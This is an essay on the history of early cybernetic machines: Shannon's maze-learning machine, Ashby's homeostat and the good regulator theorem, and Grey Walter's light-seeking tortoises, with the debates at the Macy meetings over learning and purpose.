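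The comparison with a howling line is loose, because nothing was growing in the maze and delay played no part. The trouble arose because the memory held directions for A and B from the old maze and for C from the new one.

Shannon called the machine's remedy the "discouragement circuit" in a typescript for Bell Laboratories. It counted the moves made under the goal procedure and returned the machine to exploration at the twenty-fourth, after six trips round the circle. A route that never repeats a square can take at most 24 moves in a maze of 25 squares, so if the finger hasn't arrived by then, the stored solution must be wrong. The circuit could detect that the finger had been travelling too long, but not that it was moving in a circle.

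In "Running Amok in Labyrinthine Systems," published in *Limn*, the historian Rebecca Lemov writes that the machine could never have escaped the loop without outside help. Her account overlooks the counter and makes the demonstration sound more sinister than it was.

### What the participants asked

Heinz von Foerster asked what would happen in a maze with no goal. In that case the finger explores forever, and its path must eventually repeat because the machine has only a finite number of internal states. Lawrence Frank said, "It is all too human." The psychiatrist Henry Brosin added that George Orwell should have seen it.

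When the maze contains no goal, the machine's finger is searching for something that does not exist, like the knights looking for the Grail. It can do this because the machine's wiring defines success as contact with a certain piece of metal, whether or not anyone has put that metal in the maze.

Julian Bigelow brought up the problem of finding the shortest path. The machine's stored directions do not always give the shortest route to the goal, although Sugimoto describes them as doing so. Suppose the maze contains a 2 by 2 block of squares with no partitions between them, and the goal is directly north of the starting square. If the memory of every square starts at "north", the finger hits the walls to the west and south, then moves east, north and west to the goal. It takes three moves instead of one, and will take the same three on every later run because the goal procedure only repeats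 the stored directions.

Leonard Savage considered when it is worth searching for a better route. The answer depends on how often the machine will run the maze. If a further search takes 100 moves and finds a route two moves shorter, it makes up for those moves only after 50 runs. Shannon's machine could not make this calculation and looked for another route only when the old one failed.

The machine could learn only in a limited sense. In *Computers and Automata* (1953), Shannon roughly defined a machine as learning if some measure of its success tends to improve with time across a class of environments. If success means few moves and the environments are 5 by 5 mazes, the finger machine meets this definition, since its second run through a maze takes at most 24 moves from any square it has explored. But it improves only once in each maze. Shannon described the abilities of his later mouse,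 which included forgetting a solution that no longer applied, as being only "at a very primitive level".

### Search or error correction

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined teleological behaviour as movement corrected along the way by "signals from the goal". Shannon's machine receives no such signals while it explores, so its next move is the same whether the finger is one square from the goal or eight. If somebody moves the goal halfway through the search, the finger doesn't change course, though it will still find the goal eventually.

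Taken literally, the paper's definitions put the exploring machine in the same class as the striking snake, that of purposeful behaviour without feedback. But the snake misses if the frog jumps after the strike has begun, while the machine's finger can hit any number of obstacles and still reach the goal.

Shannon said that his machine worked equally well with the signs reversed in the loop between finger and motors, although changing the sign of the feedback normally ruins a system. Reversing the connections in Wiener's moth, for example, turned it into the bedbug, which fled from the light. In Shannon's machine, reversing a motor only swaps north with south, or east with west. The machine then behaves as if it were in a mirror image of the maze, which its procedure can also solve.

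Shannon's machine has no error signal that can guide its next move, which was the error's only function in the 1943 account. A defender of that definition could say that the machine still has an error with two values, "not there" and "there". The sign of that signal does matter, because a machine that stopped whenever it was *not* touching the goal would never start. But the signal can only determine whether the machine continues.

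The machine therefore searches for its goal, and corrects errors only in smaller matters, as when the motors bring the finger back from a partition. To correct errors, a machine must sense how far off it is, or at least on which side, but to search it needs only to detect the goal on reaching it and to avoid overlooking possibilities. Error correction is far quicker in the open, but it can fail completely in a maze. If the goal lay just behind a partition, a machine that always reduced its distance from the goal would push against the partition for ever, while Shannon's finger would go round.

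Hayles (1994) misses this difference in *Boundary Disputes*. She writes that the machine carried the assumption that humans and machines are both goal-seekers "learning through corrective feedback to reach a stable state". Shannon's machine does stop at the goal, but it doesn't get there through corrective feedback.

Shannon's machine poses a problem for the 1943 classification because it seems at least as purposeful as a thermostat. It also nearly meets Perry's learning requirement, which a thermostat fails, because it keeps a direction that led the finger on to the goal and replaces one from which the finger came back. Jonas would still object that reaching the goal makes no difference to the machine.

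### Agency for the occasion

Collins (2007), in *Do Cyborgs Dream of Electronic Rats?*, examines how the participants talked about the machines. None of the Macy machines would count as an autonomous agent under the definitions researchers now use for multi-agent systems. Collins argues that the participants nevertheless granted them provisional agency for the occasion, and that the machines emerged as agents in their own right as the meetings went on.

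There is evidence for the first half of this. The group had been looking at a finger on a motorised carriage, but as Hayles notes, they soon treated it as a rat. In the transcript, Gerard speaks of "neurosis" and another participant calls the machine "psycho". Shannon himself gave his counter a psychological name, the discouragement circuit. Gerard's remark is especially good evidence because only a year earlier he had complained that the group kept sliding from "as if" to "is".

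Lemov suggests that the machine gripped its audience because they could watch it try and fail, whereas a well-trained rat would have succeeded. The remarks fit her suggestion, since the human comparisons came when the machine was stuck. "Neurosis" and "psycho" referred to the vicious circle, and "all too human" referred to the hopeless search of a maze without a goal. Limn also links Brosin's remark about Orwell to the circle, but in the transcript that remark follows the maze without a goal.

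The second half of Collins's argument is weaker, since these remarks were mostly jokes, and they were funny because everybody knew the machine was a box of relays. The published volume's editors wrote of "Shannon's innocent rat", but they added that it was not much like a real one. They thought it resembled "the notions held by certain learning theorists about rats". They also wrote that anyone who wants to understand organisms should study organisms, and that a mechanical analogy can be just as useful where it fails, because it suggests experiments nobody would otherwise have thought of.

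Hayles replies that even a failed comparison affects how we describe things, since saying that a chicken is not like a tractor still describes the chicken in terms of the tractor. That is true, and the word "neurosis" may well have encouraged some participants to think of mental illness as a fault in a circuit. But influencing how people think about patients does not make the machine an agent.

People also described the machine differently in different settings. Bell Laboratories officially treated it as an experiment in telephone switching. On 4 March 1951, less than two weeks before the Macy meeting, Hendrik Bode, whose wartime prediction rule had competed with Wiener's, cited it in the charter for a committee on digital computers. He considered it a good example of a switching circuit governed by logic, because a few rules about how the moving part leaves each square determined everything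 the machine did.

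## Ross Ashby's homeostat, 1952

The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby presented his homeostat at the ninth Macy meeting in March 1952. It corrected errors, as Wiener's moth did, and also searched, as Shannon's finger machine did. The homeostat used negative feedback to hold four magnets near their central positions. If its connections drove the magnets outward instead, it switched through other sets of connections until one held the magnets near the center again.

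Ashby directed research at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester. *Working Models and the Synthetic Method* (Asaro, 2006) dates the start of the homeostat's design to 1946 and its first public demonstration to 1948, at a meeting of researchers who recorded the brain's electrical activity. Ashby built it with war-surplus parts. According to Time's *The Thinking Machine* (1949), he thought it was the closest thing to a synthetic human brain yet designed.

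### The kitten and the fire

In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby set out to reconcile two facts. Physiologists had shown that the brain resembles a machine, and psychologists had shown that animals learn, usually changing their behaviour for the better. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may walk almost into it, spit at it or stalk it, but later it settles where it is neither too hot nor too cold. Ashby wanted to know what kind of change in a mechanism could produce this improvement without outside adjustment.

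Energy alone does not protect a system, because a car with a full tank and no driver wrecks itself sooner if the engine is running. Nor can each nerve cell work out the right activity by itself. What is right depends on what the other cells are doing and on how the world is arranged, and the cell has no access to either. Ashby's example was an engine driver who closes the throttle at a red light by bending his elbow. If he crosses to the other side of the cab, the same movement opens the throttle.

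Ashby started with essential variables, the quantities, such as temperature, that must stay within limits for an animal to survive. He counted behaviour as adaptive if it keeps these variables within their limits. The Bactra Review's *The Self-Made Tapestry* calls his definition of adaptation "more than a little Pickwickian", meaning that he used the word in an odd sense. The definition makes adaptation a kind of stability and leaves out any skill that has no bearing on survival.

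Ashby then supposed that the nervous system contains many quantities that, like the position of a switch, hold one value for a long time and suddenly jump to another. These quantities determine how the other parts affect one another. One of them jumps when an essential variable reaches a critical value, which must lie inside the lethal limit so that the change comes in time. The jump changes the connections between the parts without regard to whether the new ones are better. If the variable stays at the critical value, another quantity jumps, and this continues until the new connections move the variable back.

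Ashby called such a system ultrastable. It keeps good connections because bad ones trigger their own replacement, a process he compared to natural selection. Everything in the system can be determinate, but its changes of behaviour will look spontaneous to an observer who watches only the essential variables. If the observer can also see the switches, they will see a machine following its rules.

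One of Ashby's biological examples was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that the zoologist Herbert Jennings had exposed to a stream of carmine particles. As the particles kept coming, it bent to one side, then briefly reversed the current it makes with its cilia, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. In a second experiment, by the psychologist O. H. Mowrer, a rat on an electrified grill ran, squealed and bit at the metal until it happened to press a pedal that cut off the current. After about ten trials it went straight to the pedal.

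Ashby went further and argued that organisms *must* be ultrastable. If an animal behaves regularly in one way all day, and regularly in another way the next morning, something inside it must have held one value all day and a different one in the morning. That inference is hard to dispute, but it shows only that something jumped, not that it jumped blindly. Ashby added the blindness by defining trial and error so that each new trial is merely different from the last and no better.

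### Four magnets and 390,625 settings

Each of the homeostat's four units had a pivoted magnet, and the unit's variable was the magnet's angle from its central position. Each unit sent a current proportional to that angle to the other three units and back to itself. Every incoming current passed through a switch that set its direction and a dial that set its strength, so each of the sixteen connections had a positive or negative weight.

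If *x*₁ to *x*₄ are the four angles, then roughly

rate of change of *x*₁ = *a*₁₁*x*₁ + *a*₁₂*x*₂ + *a*₁₃*x*₃ + *a*₁₄*x*₄

and the other three angles follow similar equations with their own weights. (The simple form requires enough drag on the magnets to keep them from coasting, which troughs of water supplied.) The system is stable if every small displacement dies away. Mathematicians test this by calculating the eigenvalues of the table of weights, which are the growth rates of the patterns in which the magnets can move together. All four must have negative real parts.

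To make the machine ultrastable, Ashby used uniselectors, stepping switches with 25 positions each, to control some of the weights. He took the values at each position from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and that unit's uniselector moved to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet came back. Four uniselectors have 390,625 (25⁴) combinations of positions, though not all of them gave different behaviour.

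A simplified system of two magnets, *x* and *y*, shows how the process ends. Suppose each magnet's own feedback pulls it towards the centre, and each also feels the other:

rate of change of *x* = −*x* + *by*

rate of change of *y* = *cx* − *y*

A deviation passes from *x* to *y* with weight *c* and returns with weight *b*, so the product *bc* measures the strength of the loop. The two growth rates are −1 ± √(*bc*), so the system is stable only when *bc* is less than 1. In this example, *c* stays at 1, a uniselector controls *b*, and the magnets start at 10 and 5 degrees.

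| *b* | Loop product | Magnet *x* | Magnet *y* | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10° to 45° | 5° to 22.5° | Both swing outward, and *x* reaches its limit after 1.5 units of time |
| 3 | 3 | 45° to 50° | 22.5° to 27° | Both still move outward, so the uniselector steps again 0.2 units later |
| −1 | −1 | 50° to 0° | 27° to 0° | Both return to the centre, and the uniselector stays where it is |

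In the last stage, *x* swings about 6 degrees past the centre before settling, and within five units of time both magnets are less than a third of a degree from rest. The successful value creates negative feedback between the magnets, although no part of the machine represents this or aims at it.

### Reversed connections and a glass fibre

In his basic test, Ashby let the machine settle, reversed a connection by hand and pushed a magnet to see how it responded. When he tested a single unit feeding back into itself, the first reversal sent the magnet past its limit, and the uniselector's next position happened to be stable. After a second reversal, three positions failed and the fourth worked.

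Using two units, Ashby reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2. The uniselector then settled on a value that reversed the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, which cancelled the change. He got the same kind of compensation from three units in a ring. He compared this to a rat that has learned to turn right for food in a maze and then has to learn to turn left.

Asaro argues that a physical model like this is more than an illustration of a theory, because it can behave in ways its designer did not foresee. Ashby took advantage of this after finishing the machine by thinking up complications that had played no part in its design, such as joining two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. This made the system unstable, and the uniselectors stepped until it was stable again. When he lifted the fibre away, the system became unstable once more, because the new connections were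 stable only with the fibre in place.

Ashby's comparison with an automatic pilot shows what the extra process adds. An automatic pilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round will increase every roll until the plane crashes. A homeostat in its place would make the same mistake only until the roll reached the critical angle.

Ashby listed the machine's limits. It could not cope with a sudden catastrophe, such as a powerful spring released by one position of the magnets, because it had no warning. It would also fail if it changed a good setting too soon or kept a bad one too long. Ashby thought some of these failures counted in the machine's favour, because animals fail in the same ways. A cat, for example, stalks its prey so that the change from safety to mortal danger is as abrupt as possible. He also described a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. Her mother had several times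 smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against a hot stove. In his terms, she lacked the critical value that should have changed her behaviour.

Other limits are harder to excuse. The homeostat went from complete failure to complete success in one step, whereas a puppy learning to walk gradually becomes steadier. It also kept nothing from earlier successes, so if it adapted to one environment and then to a second, it usually had to start again when Ashby restored the first.

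### Bigelow's ball bearing

At the Macy meeting, Ashby began by defining "alive" as keeping a few essential variables within limits, like needles on a row of dials. He saw no difference between an organism's task and that of an engineer watching the dials in a ship. This comes close to the need that Jonas would soon say machines lacked. But Ashby had to stipulate that 45 degrees was the "lethal" angle. A magnet that stayed there did the homeostat no harm, so the machine had only a stand-in for need.

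The discussion went badly for a while. Ashby represented the environment as an operator, E, which turns an animal's actions into effects on the animal. The brain had to find the inverse of E. Julian Bigelow, the engineer of Wiener's wartime predictor, denied that E could in general be defined rigorously, while Walter Pitts was certain that it could. When the ecologist Evelyn Hutchinson said that the machine's searching did not look like that of invertebrates, Bigelow agreed and said the homeostat "may be a beautiful replica of something, but heaven only knows what".

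Somebody suggested that animals must have ways of finding favourable conditions besides random search, and Ashby replied that he knew of none. That claim was too strong, since his own book sets aside coughing and other inborn reflexes as ready-made adaptations. He could have said that evolution found those reflexes by random trial too, but those trials took place in the animal's ancestors.

Bigelow pressed Ashby hardest on learning. He granted that the machine found a solution, but asked why that should mean it had learned anything. The zoologist J. Z. Young added that a system has different properties after it has learned, and that the homeostat showed no such change. Ashby asked whether an animal behaves differently once it has learned something, and when Bigelow said yes, Ashby answered, "Well, the homeostat behaves differently."

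Young was factually wrong, because the uniselectors end up in new positions, so the same push on a magnet produces a different response. Bigelow raised a stronger objection, that if you bang on a box with a hole in the bottom, a ball bearing inside will eventually fall out, and by Ashby's standard the box has learned. Pitts sided with Ashby and thought the homeostat "a bit better than that". He was right, because the homeostat opposes new disturbances and starts searching again when its old solution stops working, while a ball that has fallen out does not counteract later knocks.

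Warren McCulloch then asked Bigelow whether Shannon's maze machine learned. Bigelow said it surely did, and McCulloch replied that the homeostat learned in the same sense. The comparison is fair, because both machines keep a solution while it works and lose it when their environment changes. But Bigelow's doubts were justified under a stricter standard that requires a system to get better at solving new problems of the same kind, because the homeostat's searches did not get quicker with practice.

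### What random trial is good for

Ashby recorded in his journal that Bigelow had strongly insisted that random searching has no advantage over systematic searching. Bigelow was right about the number of trials. If exactly one of 25 settings works, trying them in order takes 13 trials on average, while drawing them at random, with repeats, takes 25. The homeostat's uniselectors stepped through their positions in order, and "random" meant only that nobody had chosen the values to suit the task.

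Ashby's method reduces the design work a machine requires. Someone has to know how an ordinary automatic pilot works to connect it to the ailerons correctly, whereas an ultrastable pilot could be connected at random. Ashby estimated that stabilising an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables means adjusting at least a thousand quantities, while an ultrastable one would need about six items of specification. The ultrastable machine has to find by trial and error what the designer did not know.

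The group had argued over randomness a year earlier, at the eighth meeting. The British physicist Donald MacKay described an automaton that responded partly at random and became more likely to repeat responses that succeeded. The statistician Leonard Savage attacked its use of chance. Decision theory offers a strong argument on his side, because the average result of mixing several actions is never better than that of the best one. If one door hides food 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, an animal that tosses a coin between them eats half the time, but it would eat 60 per cent of the time if it always chose the first.

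But the animal has to find out which door is better. MacKay's automaton would start by choosing between the doors with nearly equal probability, then gradually choose the better one more often. Its occasional visits to the other door would reveal whether the odds had changed. A planner who knew enough could schedule those visits without using chance, so Savage's principle still holds. Randomness is useful to a machine that cannot work out the schedule, or that faces an opponent who would exploit a predictable one.

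Ashby made his boldest claim for random trial in a second talk at the ninth meeting, and in a philosophy journal the same year. He argued that a chess machine could outplay its designer by coming to judge positions better, not only by looking more moves ahead. The designer would need to supply only a source of random variation and a rule for keeping whatever wins, as in evolution. This was his answer to the objection that a machine contains only what its designer put in.

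Ashby's argument is sound about what is possible, but it doesn't establish how long learning would take. A won or lost game gives the machine at most one yes-or-no answer about everything it did in the game. In 2017 DeepMind showed that a program, AlphaZero, could start from random play, with only the rules, and become stronger than the best chess program then available. This vindicated Ashby's claim about designers but not learning by blind trial, because AlphaZero used its prediction errors to adjust its judgement gradually instead of discarding one whole arrangement for another.

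### A hundred parts at once

Ashby himself calculated how quickly the time needed for blind trial and error grows with the number of environments a setting must suit. He assumed that a new setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in a given environment, and that finding a stable setting for one environment takes a second on average. Finding a setting that is stable in three environments at once would then take about a minute and a half, and finding one for twenty would take 3.2 billion centuries.

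Adding parts makes stability less likely. If all the weights are drawn at random from the same range, with positive and negative values equally likely, a single magnet is stable half the time and a pair is stable a quarter of the time. If 100 parts each have an even chance of being right, and the system starts afresh unless all of them are right together, success takes about 2¹⁰⁰ trials on average, or roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰. At one trial a second, that is about 40,000 billion billion years.

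If each part keeps its setting once it is right, and the others all keep changing together, it takes about eight rounds on average to get every part right. If the parts change in turn, it still takes only about 200 trials.

Ashby therefore needed parts that could succeed separately. The homeostat did not have them, because each magnet acted on all the others. He proposed using variables that stay constant over part of their range. A variable that is not changing passes on no disturbance, so while enough of them are constant, the system divides into parts that can adapt without disturbing one another. Later, these variables start changing again and the parts join up differently. This would also explain why a child who learns two times three does not forget two times two.

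The solution works only if the environment also divides into parts. Ashby told the Macy group that many environments are neither totally interconnected nor completely separated, but have parts that are separable for a time. Bigelow replied that our environment is seldom like that. Neither had measurements, but ordinary experience supports Ashby's view at least in part, since learning to swim rarely interferes with learning to read. Tasks such as flying a plane, in which every control affects the others, are closer to what Bigelow had in mind. Ashby began building a larger machine, which he called DAMS, on the new principle, but eventually abandoned it.

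### The good regulator theorem

The homeostat finds connections that fit its surroundings without first building a model of them. Surprisingly, Ashby is also known for the opposite-sounding thesis that a regulator needs a model. In 1970 he and the engineer Roger Conant published a theorem under the title "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System".

The theorem itself is narrower. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states it for regulators that minimise the entropy of the outcome, which means making the outcome as predictable as possible. Any such regulator that is also maximally simple must be a "homomorphic image" of the system, meaning that each state of the system has one corresponding action, though several states may share an action.

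The proof is short. Suppose that in hot weather a regulator sometimes takes an action that leaves a room comfortable and sometimes one that leaves it stuffy. It could make the outcome more predictable by always taking the action that leads to whichever outcome is more common overall, so it is not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its action in a given state only when the alternatives have the same result. The simplest optimal regulator leaves out this unnecessary variation, so it follows a rule that assigns one action to each state.

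This rule is a model only in a loose sense. If opening a window is the best action in all weathers, a regulator that always opens the window satisfies the theorem, even though its behaviour doesn't depend on the weather. Predictability is also a strange measure of how good a regulator is, because one that holds a room at exactly 35 degrees, like Bedau's broken thermostat, scores perfectly.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues point out that the proof does not cover every good regulator. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between two equally good actions is optimal, but Conant and Ashby exclude it as unnecessarily complex. The mathematician John Baez and the researcher John Wentworth had made similar criticisms in blog posts. The theorem also assumes that the regulator has full knowledge of the system's state, which no animal has. Artificial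 life researchers have built many simple simulated creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model.

Virgo and colleagues proved a different theorem, which does not assume full knowledge of the system's state and also covers the artificial creatures. It applies only to deterministic systems, so it does not cover the regulator that tosses a coin. They start with an agent, an environment and a "good set" of acceptable conditions. The agent is a good regulator if there is some collection of joint states, all acceptable, that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. When the agent is in a given internal state, its "belief" is the set of environmental states that can accompany that internal state within the collection.

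Suppose, for example, that a thermostat has two internal states, on and off, and turns off at 23 degrees and on at 21. The room warms by one degree per step while the thermostat is on and cools by one degree per step while it is off. Starting from 21, the temperature runs 22, 23, 22, 21 and repeats. The room is at 21 or 22 when the thermostat is on, and at 22 or 23 when it is off. An observer can treat these ranges as the thermostat's beliefs about the temperature, and every reading that switches the thermostat updates them correctly. If the goal is to keep the room within 19 to 25 degrees, the thermostat also always "believes" that its goal is satisfied.

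The theorem shows that a system can be described in this way if and only if it is a good regulator in Virgo and colleagues' sense. The model then depends on an observer as well as the system, because the observer has to decide where the agent ends, what it is trying to do and which set of states to use. A different observer may attribute other goals and beliefs to the same machine. Virgo and colleagues add that the choice is not arbitrary, because the dynamics that make an interpretation possible are real.

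The model may also be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, yet it passes the test. A detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, is at the other extreme. The doorstop is a counterexample to Conant and Ashby's conclusion that there was no point in designing regulators except by building a model first.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) instead treats the world and the regulator as two computer programs that exchange signals. It addresses how one could tell in practice whether a cell or a servomechanism contains a model, and its theorems give a probability rather than a certainty. Such a result is closer to what an experimenter needs than a guarantee that some interpretation always exists.

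The homeostat fits the newer notion of belief in one test but not in another. When Ashby reversed a connection between two units, the old uniselector position became unstable and the machine moved to a new one. Anyone who knew the wiring could tell from the new position which way round the connection was. In another test, Ashby kept reversing a connection, and the machine settled on a position that was stable both ways. It regulated better than before, but its uniselector no longer carried any information about the connection.

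## Grey Walter's tortoises and the robots built in their tradition

The physiologist Grey Walter built machines that crossed a room on their own, steered around furniture and had a lighted hutch to return to when their batteries ran low. He called them tortoises because of their shells. Ashby's homeostat, built in the same years, stayed on a bench and moved only its magnets. Walter also gave machines of the period mock-Latin species names, some of which IEEE Spectrum lists. He named the tortoise *Machina speculatrix*, the machine that explores, and the homeostat *Machina sopora*, the machine that sleeps.

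### Walter and the Ratio Club

Walter ran the physiology department of the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, where he studied the electrical rhythms of the brain. *The first biologically inspired robots* (Holland, 2003) reconstructs the history of the tortoises from the institute's archives. Walter's son was certain that his father had said nothing about robots in the spring of 1948. By December 1949 Walter was showing two tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, to the press. He had built them at home with his wife Vivian, and six more followed in 1951.

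The idea came from the same wartime problem as Wiener's theory. Walter traced it to a conversation with the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who had come to use Walter's equipment to analyse air gunners' aiming errors. In a 1943 book, Craik had argued that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. He died in 1945, aged 31. When Walter met the American group the following year, he found them thinking along the same lines as Craik, "but with much less sparkle and humour".

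Walter belonged to the Ratio Club, a dining club that the London neurologist John Bates founded in 1949. *The Ratio Club*, by Husbands and Holland, reprints the letter in which Bates proposed it to Walter. Bates wanted people who "had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared", and he barred professors so that nobody would feel inhibited. The twenty-one members included Ashby, Alan Turing and Donald MacKay. They met in a hospital basement, after a meal and some beer, until 1955, and once more in 1958. McCulloch gave the opening talk. The club concentrated on the brain and had no anthropologists or other social scientists. It also published no transcripts, and *The origins of British cybernetics* (Holland and Husbands, 2011) argues that its influence came through its members' careers instead.

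Walter attended the tenth Macy conference, in April 1953, as a guest. His paper, "Studies on Activity of the Brain", was about his main work, not robots. There is no record of the members questioning him as they had questioned Shannon and Ashby.

### Two valves, four patterns of behaviour

Walter could not build a model brain with 10 billion cells, so he asked whether complex behaviour might depend less on the number of cells than on the connections between them. Two cells, A and B, already allow seven cases: neither is active, only A is active, only B is active, both are active independently, A drives B, B drives A, or each drives the other, which makes the behaviour alternate. Walter put the number of wiring patterns for a thousand cells at about 10 to the power of 300,000. This is right if any cell may or may not act on any cell, including itself, which gives 2 to the power of a million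 patterns. But he assumed that each pattern would produce different behaviour, and a great many would surely produce the same behaviour or none at all.

*The Design of M. Speculatrix*, an appendix to Walter's book *The Living Brain* (1953), lists the tortoise's parts as "two receptors, two nerve cells, two effectors". The effectors were motors, one to drive the single front wheel and one to steer it. The first receptor was a photocell on the steering column, so it always faced the way the wheel was heading. The second was a switch under the loosely hung shell, which closed when the shell touched something or a slope tipped it.

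The "nerve cells" were two radio valves. The first amplified the signal from the photocell, and the second amplified it again. Each valve worked a relay that controlled the power to the motors. A moderate light moved only the second relay, whose signal had been amplified twice, while a bright light moved both.

| Condition | Driving motor | Steering motor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Half speed | Full speed | The tortoise loops about while the photocell sweeps the horizon |
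| Moderate light | Full speed | Off | It runs forward with the wheel locked |
| Bright light | Full speed | Half speed | It veers away |
| Shell touching something | Half and full by turns | Full and half by turns | It turns and pushes until it is free |

In the last case, the switch connected the output of the second valve back to the input of the first, so the pair stopped amplifying and began to oscillate about once a second. This is the seventh of Walter's cases, in which each cell drives the other. The tortoise's drive motor ran in one direction only, but the tortoise could back away after a collision because its front wheel could swing right round. Asaro writes, incorrectly, that it reversed the motor.

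### One run

Suppose the tortoise starts in a dark corner, with a lamp across the room. It moves off in loops. When the photocell sweeps past the lamp, the steering motor stops and the tortoise speeds up. The wheel now points at the lamp, but the body usually doesn't, so the tortoise follows a curve and the lamp leaves the photocell's view. Steering starts again, and the photocell may turn almost full circle before it picks up the lamp. Each time, the body ends up pointing a little closer to the lamp. A faint light stops the steering only briefly, but the pauses lengthen as the tortoise gets nearer, until the steering stays off for as long as the photocell faces the light.

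When the shell hits the stool, the valves oscillate, and the tortoise butts and turns along the edge. An oscillating circuit does not amplify, so the tortoise cannot respond to the lamp. After the shell swings free, one more oscillation carries the tortoise clear, and it resumes its approach. Close to the lamp, the first relay opens and the tortoise veers off. It then circles or wanders away towards a dimmer light.

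Wiener's moth, with its two photocells, would have held a much straighter course than the tortoise. Walter wrote that a second photocell would make the tortoise a better "self-directing missile" but a worse animal, because somebody would first have to aim it roughly at the target. With one photocell, the tortoise never measures how far off course it is. It corrects its heading by repeatedly losing the light and searching for it again, so it combines the search of Shannon's machine with the error correction of the torpedo.

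### Going home

Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a battery charger inside the hutch. With a fresh battery, the tortoise turned away from the lamp. As the battery ran down, the valves amplified less, so the same lamp no longer triggered the retreat and the tortoise could drive in. The charger then held it still until the battery was full, after which the lamp drove it out again. The "hunger" was a side effect of the weakening valves, since nothing in the circuit measured the charge.

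This is ingenious, but the more a tortoise needs the hutch, the closer it must be to find it. Suppose a fresh tortoise responds to the lamp at 4 feet and retreats from it at 1 foot, and that each valve then comes to amplify half as much. The retreat depends on one valve, so it now needs twice the light. Because light falls off with the square of the distance, the retreat begins at about 8 inches. The approach depends on both valves, so it needs four times the light and begins only at 2 feet.

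Walter admitted that most of his creatures, left to themselves, "would perish by the wayside". Holland found no record that the whole recharging cycle ever worked. The lamp once set the hutch on fire, and nobody fitted a charger to the replacement hutch. Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie* nevertheless presents it as routine for the tortoises to dance near the hutch until their batteries ran low and then go in.

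Even as a design, the hutch is relevant to Jonas's objection that machines have no needs. A tortoise stops when its battery is flat, whereas the homeostat had only a stand-in for need. The tortoise would still not have met Jonas's full standard, because anyone can recharge it.

### What Walter claimed and what the photographs show

Walter wanted his model animal to have traits including curiosity, self-regulation and free will "in the sense of unpredictability". To demonstrate free will, he started Elsie at an equal distance from two equal lights. In the old philosophical puzzle, Buridan's ass starves between two identical piles of hay. The tortoise avoids this deadlock because its photocell turns and detects one light before the other, so it approaches that light first. Once that light becomes too bright, the tortoise may leave for the second. Walter concluded that being capable of choice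 did not require "any mysterious power, only an ability to change a point of view".

Grey Walter was right that breaking a tie takes no special faculty. But a pencil balanced on its point also falls one way or the other, and nobody would call that a choice. The tortoise's direction depended on where its photocell was pointing. It seemed unpredictable because onlookers did not know that angle, and anyone who did could have predicted the direction fairly well.

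The tortoise carried a small headlamp that went out whenever a light stopped the steering motor. In front of a mirror, the photocell detected the headlamp's reflection, which stopped the steering and turned the headlamp off. With the reflection gone, the steering and headlamp came back on and the cycle repeated, making the tortoise flicker and jig. In *Scientific American* in 1950, Walter wrote that a biologist who saw an animal do this would be justified in crediting it with "a capacity for self-recognition". In a passage that Nautilus quotes, he went as far as "some degree of self-awareness".

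According to a caption from Walter's institute, the dance occurred "always and only" at a mirror, and recognising oneself might depend on perceiving one's own effect on the surroundings. That hypothesis is sensible, but the flicker does not require a mirror. Although a steady candle would not set it off, a person who covered a torch each time the tortoise turned towards it would, and Walter himself reported something similar when two tortoises met. The circuit reacts differently to a light that depends on what the tortoise does, but it has no way to register that dependence or attribute it to itself.

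The dance may not have happened as Walter described it. To record the tortoises' paths, he fixed candles to their backs and left the camera shutter open. The candles were bright enough to attract a tortoise, and in one picture Elsie chases the reflection of its own candle in a polished fire-screen. A candle stays lit when the photocell faces it, so it cannot cause the flicker. Holland points out that the surviving mirror photograph shows a regular advance and withdrawal, nothing like the tangled path in Walter's published drawing. He thinks Elsie was simply approaching the light, bumping into the glass and backing off.

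The other evidence is mixed too. In the picture with two lights, Elsie visits the left one and then the right, but Holland could find no light in the right place to explain the last half of the crossing. Another photograph, supposedly of the retreat from bright light, could equally show a tortoise that kept losing track of the lamp. Part of a 1950 BBC newsreel ran at double speed, and somebody had almost certainly disabled Elsie's steering for the closing shot of her heading home. The photographs do establish that the tortoises explored, homed in on lights, got past obstacles and entered the hutch. The University of Bristol's *Grey Walter and his tortoises* describes two working replicas, begun in 1995 because the surviving original was too fragile for long experiments. Experiments with replicas can test the design but can't establish what Elsie did in 1950.

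The tortoise could not learn. Walter built a separate circuit for learning, CORA, based on Pavlov's experiments with dogs. Boden explains in *Grey Walter’s Anticipatory Tortoises* that a tortoise connected to CORA would learn to approach at the sound of a whistle if the whistle had repeatedly come just before a flash of light. CORA made far less impression than the tortoises, which most scientists dismissed as toys. Walter had partly invited this dismissal, as Asaro quotes him describing the tortoise as "in the nature of a toy rather than a tool".

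### Several goals and one circuit

McCulloch had argued that when two goals conflict, the circuit for one must inhibit the circuit for the other. The tortoise needed no separate inhibitory connection because the same two valves handled both light and obstacles, and while they were dealing with an obstacle they could do nothing else. In notes from about 1960, which Holland prints in full, Walter called obstacle avoidance "prepotent" over the other patterns.

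Those notes also describe a use for positive feedback that the 1943 theory of purpose had missed. The tortoise approaches a light by negative feedback, which reduces an error, but it gets round a stool by positive feedback, in which the signal goes round the two valves and grows until it reaches a limit. McCulloch and Pitts had treated that kind of runaway as a disease. In the tortoise it serves the goal by producing the persistent, varied pushing that clears the way to the lamp. A system can therefore be goal-directed as a whole even if one of its parts, taken alone, is unstable by design.

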